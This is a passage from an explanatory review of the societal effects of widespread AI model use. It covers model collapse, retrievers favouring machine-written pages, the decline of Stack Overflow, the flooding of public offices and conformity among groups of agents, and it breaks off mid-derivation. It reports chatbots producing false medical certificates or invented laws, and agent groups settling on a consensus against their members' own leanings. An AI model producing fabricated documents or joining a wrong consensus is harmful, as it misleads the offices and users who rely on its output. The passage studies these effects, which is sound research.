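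The evidence is less certain for approaches than for style. Competitions that Burtch estimated to have more AI-written code also had more similar approaches, but the association was about half as strong as for the text. Contestants have an unusually strong reason to differ, since copying everyone else's approach will not win a competition.

Burtch's pattern is almost the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues found in chatbots, which express similar content in different words. He suggests this is because people make some choices themselves and delegate others to the AI. A contestant tells the assistant which algorithm to use but lets it name the variables, so only the names converge. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story idea delegates the idea. If he is right, ideas in programming could converge too once people ask an AI agent to win a competition and let it choose the approach.

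### When sameness is a loss

If a million people ask for the boiling point of water at sea level, they should all get the same answer. Shared spelling and variable names are useful too, because they make other people's work easier to read. In these cases, Thejaswi and colleagues' θ is close to zero, so nobody loses when others conform.

Sameness does harm when people benefit from one another's differences. Readers want more than one kind of story, and a research field is more likely to solve a hard problem if its members try several approaches. Even when every answer is correct, readers lose something if all the answers select the same few facts. An account of the Berlin Wall may be accurate and still leave out what local historians consider most important, and if everyone reads the same account, nobody will point out the omission. Similar code can also share weaknesses. Programs that all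 use 42 as their random seed do little harm, but a flaw in a software library that every assistant recommends would affect all the programs that use it.

Better individual models could prevent much of this, and testers can check each model separately by repeating the same request, as Jiang and colleagues did. By the formula for matching ideas, two models are no more likely to give the same idea than the more repetitive of them is to repeat its own. So if every model's suggestions vary widely, the suggestions from the whole collection do too.

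A simple change to the prompt may make answers less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were as good.

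If less common answers are as good as the common one, a company loses nothing by offering more variety. But where most users like the common answer a little better, a company that gives some of them a different one will get lower ratings than its rivals, while the benefit goes mainly to other people. Training methods that reward variety directly would have to overcome this incentive to give everyone the common answer.

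## Machine-written text in training data and search results

Many chatbot answers end up on web pages. AI companies collect web pages to train new models, and search engines and chatbots retrieve them to answer questions. Either way, one model's output can become another's input, much as a recommender learns from clicks on its own recommendations.

### Estimates of machine-written text online

Estimates of the machine-written share of the web range from a tenth to three-quarters, mainly because researchers count different things. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Open Pangram looks for patterns of wording more typical of AI than of people. In July 2026, it flagged 10% of all pages and more than a third of those published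 since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In early 2026, it flagged about 9% of pages on commercial (.com) addresses, compared with 1% on .edu and .gov addresses.

In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite counted only articles and lists that AI had mostly written. Graphite found that these made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and that the share has stayed close to half since early 2025. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, gives the highest figure in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (2025) because it counts every new page that contains any AI text.

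Detectors make mistakes, but too few to explain these differences. Pew Research Center, which published Bestvater and colleagues' study, notes that Open Pangram flagged around 1% of pages collected before ChatGPT existed, so the true share for July 2026 may be closer to 9% than 10%. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, which wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.07% to 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with leading models. Graphite did not test them on AI drafts that a person had edited, which are probably common and harder to detect.

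### Why repeated training loses variety

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when successive models train on the output of earlier ones. In the simplest example, the model is a normal distribution, or bell curve. Each generation is trained by estimating the curve's mean and variance from *n* values, and it generates *n* new values by drawing them from the fitted curve. The next generation trains only on those new values.

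The best-fitting variance is the average squared distance between the values *x*ᵢ and their own mean, *x̄*. If the true mean is μ, then

(1/*n*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − μ)² − (*x̄* − μ)².

The first term on the right is on average equal to the true variance, σ². The second is on average σ²/*n*, because a sample's mean misses the true mean by a little. The expected variance after one generation is therefore σ²(1 − 1/*n*), and after *t* generations it is

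σ²(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ.

Suppose people's heights have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100, and each generation trains on 100 heights. The expected variance is 99 after one generation, 90.4 after ten and 36.6 after a hundred, which is a standard deviation of about 6 cm. If the mean were still 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm would have fallen from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,100.

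The mean also drifts. Its expected squared distance from 170 cm equals the variance lost so far, which is 63.4 after a hundred generations, so a drift of about 8 cm would be typical. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* would remove the bias in the variance and keep the expected variance at 100, but only because a few runs would end up with a very large variance. In the median run, the variance would still fall to about 36.

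Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 heights per generation, the expected variance after a hundred generations is still 99. Language models train on far more text, but few of those texts mention any given rare fact. If one text in a million mentions a certain village, a random sample of a million texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. If a model trains on a sample without the village's name, later models trained only on that model's output can't recover it.

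Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 *Nature* paper. Their experiments, which included language models, kept the amount of training data constant and drew each new sample from the latest model. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events disappeared and the models' behaviour narrowed considerably. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for normal distributions if machine-made data fully replace real data, but adds that keeping even 1% real data changes this result.

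### Adding new data to the old

Old web pages remain online when models write new ones, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data for each generation of models with adding to it. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each generation trained only on stories written by the previous one, error on the original stories rose. By the eighth generation, one model wrote "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant" in its output. When each generation trained on the new stories and all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell.

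GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so "real" here only means that the stories came from outside the loop. The results for images were less reassuring. With accumulated data, models that generated faces got worse much more slowly, but the faces still lost details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model estimates how an outcome depends on *d* inputs. The first model trains on *T* real examples whose outcomes contain random noise of variance σ². Each later model trains on outcomes that the previous model generated, with fresh noise added. The first model's expected squared error is

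*E* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, and generation *n* has an error of *nE*. If the data accumulate, the newest batch in generation *i* is only 1/*i* of the total. Its noise moves the estimate 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The error in generation *n* is then

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64*E*.

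Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered replacing the old data with ever larger batches from the latest model. The error still grew without limit, though slowly, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more data. The table shows the errors as multiples of *E*. The values in the last two columns are approximations for *T* much larger than *d*.

| Generation | Replaced | Accumulated | Replaced by growing batches | Same amount of real data |
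|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 5.2 | 0.01 |

The last column shows why researchers can disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, which doesn't happen here. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error much larger than the same amount of real data would produce. By that definition, the accumulating models do collapse, because their error is 1.63*E*, while a hundred batches of real data would have reduced it to about 0.01*E*.

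This difference also clarifies a more alarming result. *Context Collapse* cites a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% machine-made data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. A model can stop improving without getting worse, so the proof is compatible with a limit on the error.

### Which condition the web resembles

The web is closer to accumulation than to replacement. Most pages in Bestvater and colleagues' July 2026 sample still appeared to be human work, and people continue to publish. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models produced all the data added after the first generation. On the web, people also choose which chatbot answers to publish, and they correct some of them first.

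Older pages don't cover newer subjects, however. A model learning about a 2026 election or new software depends on recent pages, more than a third of which show signs of AI authorship. If the average share for the whole web stays low, it may hide losses in such areas.

Developers also add machine-written text to training data on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no harm in large-scale training from mixing natural text with web text that a model had rephrased. Model-written textbook-style passages, however, produced patterns associated with model collapse. The study covered a single round of training, so it doesn't show what happens when models are repeatedly trained on other models' output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable only if the share of real data is high enough.

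Filtering can remove most machine-written text. In Graphite's tests, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged 1.8% of human articles and missed 1.4% of AI articles. At those rates, filtering 10,000 pages, 1,000 of them machine-written, would remove 986 machine-written pages and about 160 human ones. Of the roughly 8,850 pages left, 14 would be machine-written. That would cut the machine-written share from 10% to 0.16%, which is still more than the 0.1% in Dohmatob and colleagues' proof. Edited machine-written drafts would probably get through more often.

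Developers can instead check machine-written text and keep what passes. If a model writes a thousand programs and a developer keeps only those that pass a set of tests, the tests add information that the model didn't have. But such checks remove errors without restoring variety. In the example of heights, a check that each generated height is humanly possible would pass nearly all of them, even as the tallest heights disappeared from the data.

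This loop can do harm even when every model behaves well. Each bell curve fits its data as well as possible, and a tester who compared it with those data would find nothing wrong. Comparing it with the original heights would reveal the loss, which is why a collection of text from before ChatGPT is useful. AI companies can break the loop by training on such archives and on new human writing, and they have good reason to, since their own models would get worse otherwise. But a company can keep records only of what its own models wrote, so it would need a shared labeling system to recognize rivals' text reliably.

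### How retrievers score pages

Machine-written pages can also reach users without any retraining. A search engine, or a chatbot that searches the web, first uses a retriever to select promising passages. Term-based retrievers count the words that a passage shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words. Dense retrievers turn the query and each passage into embeddings, the lists of numbers also used to compare chatbot answers. They multiply the corresponding numbers in the two lists, add up the results, and rank the passages with the highest totals first.

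Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for topic and one for polish, and a query has the embedding (1, 0.2). A human-written passage with (0.9, 0.1) scores 1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92. A machine-written version of the same passage with (0.9, 0.6) scores 1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.02 and ranks higher, although it is no more relevant. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers that don't have such clear individual meanings, but training can still make style affect the score.

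### Do retrievers favour machine-written text?

In 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that dense retrievers rank machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning, a tendency they called source bias. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite human passages and mixed both versions in one collection. Xion and Nejdl reproduced the result in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026). For scientific claims, the retriever TAS-B ranked a correct human passage first 20.0% of the time and a machine-written version first 31.7%.

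However, all of these retrievers had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages labelled as relevant. Before that training, a retriever called Contriever ranked the human-written version first more often, by 27.7% to 22.7%. Afterwards, it ranked the machine-written version first more often, by 31.0% to 24.0%. Xion and Nejdl conclude that the bias comes from training and isn't inherent in dense retrievers.

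Their results are less uniform than this conclusion suggests. They tested four retrievers on two datasets. After training on MS MARCO, the retrievers ranked the machine-written version first more often than the human-written one in seven of the eight combinations. But in three of the eight, this preference had been even stronger before the training.

A larger study supports the main conclusion. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The other eight had mixed preferences.

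Huang and colleagues suggest that retrievers learn from the labels to reward style. Passages labelled as relevant tend to have more predictable wording than others, and so does machine-written text. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was only about −0.02 to −0.03. When Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retriever's own network, the more predictable version of a passage scored higher no more often than chance. Huang and colleagues could still reduce the bias by balancing the style of the training passages, or by removing the part of the embedding that reflects the difference in style.

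Retrievers' bias toward machine-written text could grow if they train on machine-written pages. When Xion and Nejdl trained the retriever Contriever on human-written answers to common questions, it strongly favoured human text (41.7% versus 14.6%). When they trained it on machine-written versions of the same answers, it favoured machine-written text (36.7% versus 22.1%).

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that term-based retrievers favour human-written text when people write the queries, because its wording matches theirs more closely. This preference weakens or reverses when a language model writes the queries. Human-written pages may therefore lose an advantage as chatbots do more of the searching.

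A search method that favors human wording can still return harmful pages. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, added deliberately harmful pages to a collection. BM25, a standard term-based method, let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers based on language models let through less.

### Machine-written pages in real search results

These experiments compare two versions of the same passage, but real search engines also use other signals, such as a site's reputation. AI articles seem to rank rather poorly in Google Search. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* classified only 14% of ranking articles as AI-generated. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Surfer, the detector Graphite used in 2025, wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones.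 With those error rates, the true share would be about 10%.

That is far below the AI share of new articles, which is about half. But the comparison exaggerates how well Google keeps AI-written articles out of its results. Search results include many articles from before ChatGPT, and older sites have had more time to build a reputation. A fairer test would compare articles of the same age on similar sites.

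Chatbots vary widely in how often they cite machine-written pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) ran an AI-text detector on the sources that four chatbots cited for 712 queries. The detector classified 27.8% of Copilot's sources as AI-generated, compared with 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. About 97% of the flagged sources came from outside the 25 most-cited websites, so blocking a few large sites would make little difference.

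The selection of sources can add its own bias. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which Kakimov and colleagues examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. For questions on sensitive subjects such as money and health, the summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for search rank.

In the simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), which included models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a chatbot's answers collapsed when it retrieved articles it had written. The study left for future work cases where one model retrieves another's articles, which matter more on a web with many models.

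### An encyclopedia written by AI

The best-documented case of chatbots citing an AI-written reference work is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and edits the articles. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, and 24.9 million of Wikipedia. Wikipedia therefore had 70 times as many AI citations but about 1,600 times as many visits from search engines, so Grokipedia is much more prominent in AI answers than its human readership would suggest. Grokipedia is still a minor source overall, and beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes a test in which Grokipedia appeared in about 2% of ChatGPT's responses.

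Many Grokipedia articles closely resemble Wikipedia's. PolitiFact found some that were nearly identical except for wrong or missing references. A chatbot that cites both sites may therefore be citing the same text twice. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and a partner university compared almost 18,000 pairs of articles and found that a substantial minority of Grokipedia's differed markedly in sources and political leaning. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) nevertheless credits the site with finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

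For several months in 2026, Grokipedia also stopped correcting its articles. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no decisions on suggested edits after late April. They compared copies of about 480 articles archived before and after April 24 and found no changes to the text. The article on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company had gone public in June. Monakhova reported in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that updates had resumed by late September. In the meantime, a chatbot could have quoted an article accurately and still given its users outdated information.

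### Who could break the search loop

Some of these failures come from a single system. A tester can detect a retriever's preference for machine-written text by showing it pairs of passages, and Huang and colleagues' changes to training would reduce that preference. Likewise, xAI could have kept its articles up to date, or at least told readers that it had stopped updating them.

An unbiased retriever would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a chatbot gets a date wrong and five websites publish articles based on its answer. A second chatbot finds five pages that agree and confidently repeats the date. It has reported its sources faithfully and would pass a test of whether its citations support its answer. But all five pages rely on the same answer, so their agreement adds no evidence that the date is right, just as agreement among models that always make the same mistakes adds no evidence.

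The companies that run search engines and chatbots are best placed to interrupt this. They can trace a claim to its earliest source, count pages that copy one another as a single source, and prefer sites that correct errors openly. One company can do this for its own users without waiting for its rivals. Excluding all machine-written pages would be cruder, because it would remove accurate pages along with false ones, as well as some human writing that detectors mistook for AI.

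## Question sites, encyclopedias and public offices under widespread chatbot use

Language models learned much of their programming from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and volunteers answer them. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead gets a quick answer, but others who would have read a public answer can't find it later. Chatbots can also overload a shared service, for example by helping so many people write to a public office that its staff fall behind. Both harms are externalities, so a test of the conversation would miss them and find only a correct answer and a satisfied user.

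### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow received 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In September 2026 it received 969, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives lower counts for some months, such as 1,076 instead of 1,705 for June 2026, but the fall since 2014 is about 99% either way. Meanwhile, the share of developers in the site's surveys who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

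Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, and the number of monthly questions had fallen by nearly half by November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older trend. Two were mathematics sites, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The other two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China.

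Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose posts on one site fall to 67% of their earlier level while posts on the comparison sites fall to 89%. The relative fall is then 1 − 0.67/0.89, or 25%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the same relative fall for Stack Overflow by the end of April 2023. The average fall over the first six months was 15%. For questions alone, the average was 10%, which was only marginally significant. They consider 25% a lower bound because some users of the comparison sites probably switched to ChatGPT too.

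*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) objects that posting trends in the communities compared in earlier studies were already diverging before ChatGPT existed. Its estimate for Reddit rules out a fall in posting of more than 3.4%. One of its comparisons seemed to show a loss, but those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year relative to the same controls. The objection is less damaging to the Stack Overflow result, because that result held when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allowed each site its own trend. People go to Reddit for company as well as answers, so they may have less reason to leave it for a chatbot.

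The comparison can't extend beyond mid-2023, because models later became good at mathematics and available in Russia and China. For later years, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) projected Stack Overflow's own earlier trend forward in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. By November 2025, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was around 80% below that projection.

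Because the 80% figure has no comparison sites behind it, it includes the effect of anything else that drove people away. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) treats AI as something that accelerated the decline, not as its only cause. It mentions a moderators' strike in 2023 over unclear AI policies and protests in 2024 over a data partnership with OpenAI. A site's decline can also drive more people away, because questions get fewer answers when fewer volunteers read them. Chatbots are probably the main reason for the collapse since 2022, but their exact share is unknown.

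### Which questions disappeared

The drop in posting went beyond duplicates, whose loss would have mattered little to the public. Duplicates make up only about 3% of posts, according to an estimate that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite. They found no significant change in the votes that posts received, a rough measure of quality. Posts by people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before fell by just over a fifth relative to the comparison sites, while posts by first-time users fell by only 8%.

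Over a longer period, easy questions did disappear fastest. Han and colleagues used a language model to classify 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly in topics that already had plenty of material on the site, where chatbots should be most reliable and another public answer adds least.

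The number of advanced questions fell sharply even though their share rose. KIberblick's counts show that the site received 96% fewer questions in December 2025 than in November 2022. If the Python percentages hold for the whole site, every 100 questions before ChatGPT included 33 basic and 15 advanced ones. Three years later, those 100 had shrunk to about four, of which two were advanced. So the site lost nearly all of its basic questions and more than four-fifths of its advanced ones.

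The people who answer questions are also leaving. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). As a result, someone with a question too hard for a chatbot may find nobody on the site who can help.

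Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's reply to predictions of its demise, that people have changed how they access knowledge but the knowledge is still there. This is true of the old answers, but when new software fails, somebody has to find out why and publish the solution. Developers still solve such problems, but the solution may now stay in a private chat, where the AI company can learn from it but its competitors and the public can't. *Coding Alone?* found a related change on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Developers' output became less closely tied to how much they took part in public reviews and comments.

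### Fewer readers for Wikipedia

Wikipedia has lost far less of its audience. In October 2025 its host, the Wikimedia Foundation, reported that human page views were down roughly 8% from a year earlier. In a statement reproduced by FlowingData (2025), the Foundation's Marshall Miller attributed the decline to generative AI, social media and search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's own text.

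The 8% figure depends on how well the Foundation can tell people from bots, which accounted for more than 88 billion views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. The Foundation noticed unusually high traffic around May 2025 and traced it to bots designed to evade detection. It then improved its detection and reclassified the traffic from March to August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. If the 2024 figures still count similar bots as people, part of the 8% drop comes from the change in measurement.

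The Foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. That is a prediction, and the 8% figure covers only reading. However, a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues found that people both read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is an effective substitute.

The two sites may have fared so differently because of how they collect knowledge. Questions are themselves contributions to Stack Overflow, so the site loses one whenever someone asks a chatbot instead. Most Wikipedia readers never edit, so when a reader turns to a chatbot, the site usually loses only a page view. The damage to Wikipedia would come later, if fewer readers become editors.

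### How accurate advice could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how far such losses could go. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone can share, and knowledge of one's own situation. A doctor, for example, has to understand the disease and know the patient's symptoms. People who work to understand their own situation produce a little general knowledge as a by-product, like a programmer who fixes her own bug and posts the solution. They ignore this by-product when deciding how hard to work, because one person's contribution hardly changes the total.

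General knowledge also goes out of date. Let *V* be the community's uncertainty about the world in general (as a variance), *P* the information that people's efforts add in one period, and *S* the uncertainty that new developments create. Uncertainty in the next period is then

*V*′ = 1/(1/*V* + *P*) + *S*.

If *V* = 1, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0.5, uncertainty stays at 1. Suppose an AI system then gives everyone good personal advice, so people halve their efforts and *P* falls to 0.5. Uncertainty rises to 1.17 in the next period and eventually to 1.28. In the full model it rises further. Personal effort is worth less when there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so people cut back again.

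Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Let ε be the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for a little more effort falls by 1%. Let *X* = 1/*V* be the stock of general knowledge. When *X* is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², and the effort people choose is proportional to *X* to the power ε/2.

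If a small stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. When ε is 2, the effort people choose falls only to a half, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. When ε is 6, it falls to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge keeps shrinking toward zero. The dividing line is ε = 4, where a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

With ε below 4, more accurate AI advice reduces general knowledge but doesn't destroy it. With ε above 4, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a substantial stock if the advice is only moderately accurate, but general knowledge disappears in the long run if accuracy passes a certain level, whatever the starting point. Personal advice then becomes worthless too, under the model's assumption that it has no value without general knowledge.

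A more accurate model can make the outcome worse in this case, even though each person is right to use its advice. In most of the earlier cases, a better model helped at least somewhat.

The extreme result relies on assumptions that may not hold. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure the elasticity of effort, on which the collapse depends. Institutions can also keep this elasticity low. Doctors, for example, have to complete years of training no matter how good AI advice is.

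The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which *Cognitive Commons* describes as increasingly hard to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension. If AI produces some general knowledge but can't fully replace human effort, a collapse is still possible, but some knowledge survives it. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, so no older people can pass on what they know.

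Stack Overflow's decline matches the first step of the model, in which people contribute less to a shared stock of knowledge. It does not test the last step, because question counts don't measure whether programmers now make worse decisions.

Acemoglu and colleagues' calculations support deliberately reducing the accuracy of AI advice. The MIT Stone Center describes a policy that starts with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI and then permanently caps its accuracy. *Cognitive Commons* calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible in most cases, and instead recommends strengthening the institutions that collect and check human knowledge. This recommendation is consistent with another result of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, that better pooling of what people learn always improves welfare.

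### More and longer letters to public offices

Public offices may face too many contributions instead of too few. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. The definition counts ordinary chatbots as agents, so it includes complaints that a chatbot drafts and a person submits by hand.

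The study distinguishes between receiving more requests and receiving more complex ones. Suppose an office receives 100 two-page letters a week. It has twice as many pages to read if it gets 200 such letters, or if each letter grows to four pages. Limiting each person to one letter might prevent the increase in number but would not make the letters shorter.

The researchers looked for cases in 12 countries. They started with 2,288 candidate services and kept 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other reputable source that attributed the change to AI. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and half involved both. In 87%, the cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text.

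Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Shah and Levy found a sharp rise since 2022 in the share of US federal court cases that people bring without a lawyer, and in the length of those cases.

In 69% of the 84 cases, government officials blamed AI, and officials in so many countries and services are unlikely to all be mistaken. But an official who recognizes a chatbot's style still can't tell whether the sender would have written anyway. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some surges began before ChatGPT. The cases also include only services where somebody had noticed a problem, so they can't show how common flooding is. The count may even be too low, because AI use is hard to spot in a short online form.

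### Valid requests and worthless ones

Some of these cases involve models that behave badly on their own. In Brazil, people tried to obtain disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. A chatbot that produces a false certificate, or invents a law to support a claim, fails an ordinary test of refusals or accuracy, and fixing that model would help. The clear examples of good behaviour adding up to harm are those in which a chatbot helps someone make a truthful request that the office ought to consider.

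Most of the 84 cases seem to involve ordinary people acting in good faith, but a sincere request can still be hopeless. The German claimants now challenge refusals more often because it is easy, and there is no evidence that their chance of success has risen. Success rates could help to distinguish a surge of valid claims from a surge of hopeless ones. Suppose a court used to hear 1,000 claims a year and uphold 400. If claims rise by 55% and the new ones are as strong as the old, the court will uphold 620 and the success rate will stay at 40%. If none of the additional claims has merit, the court will still uphold 400 and the rate will fall to 26%.

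Volunteers who maintain free software could face the same problem with AI-written bug reports. Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week and needs one hour to check a report. Five reports of bugs that don't exist would use up the week and improve nothing. If chatbots instead wrote ten accurate, useful reports, the maintainer could still check only five that week, and the other five people would have to wait.

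A surge of valid requests also means that more people are seeking what they are entitled to, a benefit that backlog counts don't measure. People who apply for a benefit or appeal a decision have to understand the rules, write in the expected style, find documents and meet deadlines. Chatbots make much of this easier, especially for people who could not have written a legal argument themselves. Some governments have relied on these obstacles, or even maintained them on purpose, to hold down demand. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If more entitled people now claim, the government will spend more, but it already owed them that money.

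Governments explicitly responded in 56% of the cases. In 25% they introduced their own AI tools, for example to analyse public comments. In 17% they made requests harder to submit. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Fees and limits are quick to introduce and usually work, but they deter poor people and those less used to computers, who gain most from a chatbot's help. Simpler forms and automatic payments would avoid this, but they can take years and often require new laws.

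A chatbot company could do little about valid requests except help fewer people, but the office can change the procedure for everyone, including people who apply without a chatbot.

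## Groups of AI agents whose members behave well alone

AI agents that work in a group can influence each other directly because they read one another's messages, code and decisions. People who write to a public office with a chatbot's help affect one another only by adding to the office's backlog. Several experiments with groups of agents found collective misalignment, in which a group settles on behaviour contrary to what its members choose alone. This runs against developers' hope that the agents will catch each other's mistakes.

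### How conformity can outweigh an agent's own leaning

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 50 agents that ran on the same language model. Each agent supported one of two opposing opinions. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it what the other 49 supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. They tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most political and a few trivial, such as cats or dogs.

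If *N*_A of the *N* agents support opinion A and *N*_B support opinion B, the group opinion is

*m* = (*N*_A − *N*_B)/*N*.

It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly divided. For almost all models and opinion pairs, the probability that an agent picks A was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so *P* rises from 0 to 1 as support for A grows. The parameter β measures conformity. An agent with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a high β nearly always joins a clear majority. The term *h* is the agent's own leaning, and is positive if the agent favours A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours and with an outside magnetic field.

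Suppose β is 2. The table compares agents that lean slightly toward A with agents that lean toward it more strongly.

| Current support for A | Chance of picking A if *h* = 0.1 | Chance of picking A if *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 5% | 4% | 8% |

If *h* is 0.1 and 30% of the group supports A, the next agent picks A only 23% of the time. Support for A keeps falling until it levels off at about 3.5%, so the group settles on B although every member leans toward A. If *h* is 0.3, the next agent's chance of picking A is always higher than A's current share of support, and A recovers from any starting point.

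### The threshold for a lasting wrong consensus

The group opinion stops drifting when the average new answer matches it. If an answer counts as 1 for A and −1 for B, the average answer is 2*P*(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. A steady state therefore satisfies

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

Suppose the agents lean toward A, so *h* is positive. A wrong consensus is a steady state in which B leads, so *m* = −*u* for some *u* between 0 and 1. Substituting this and solving for *h* gives

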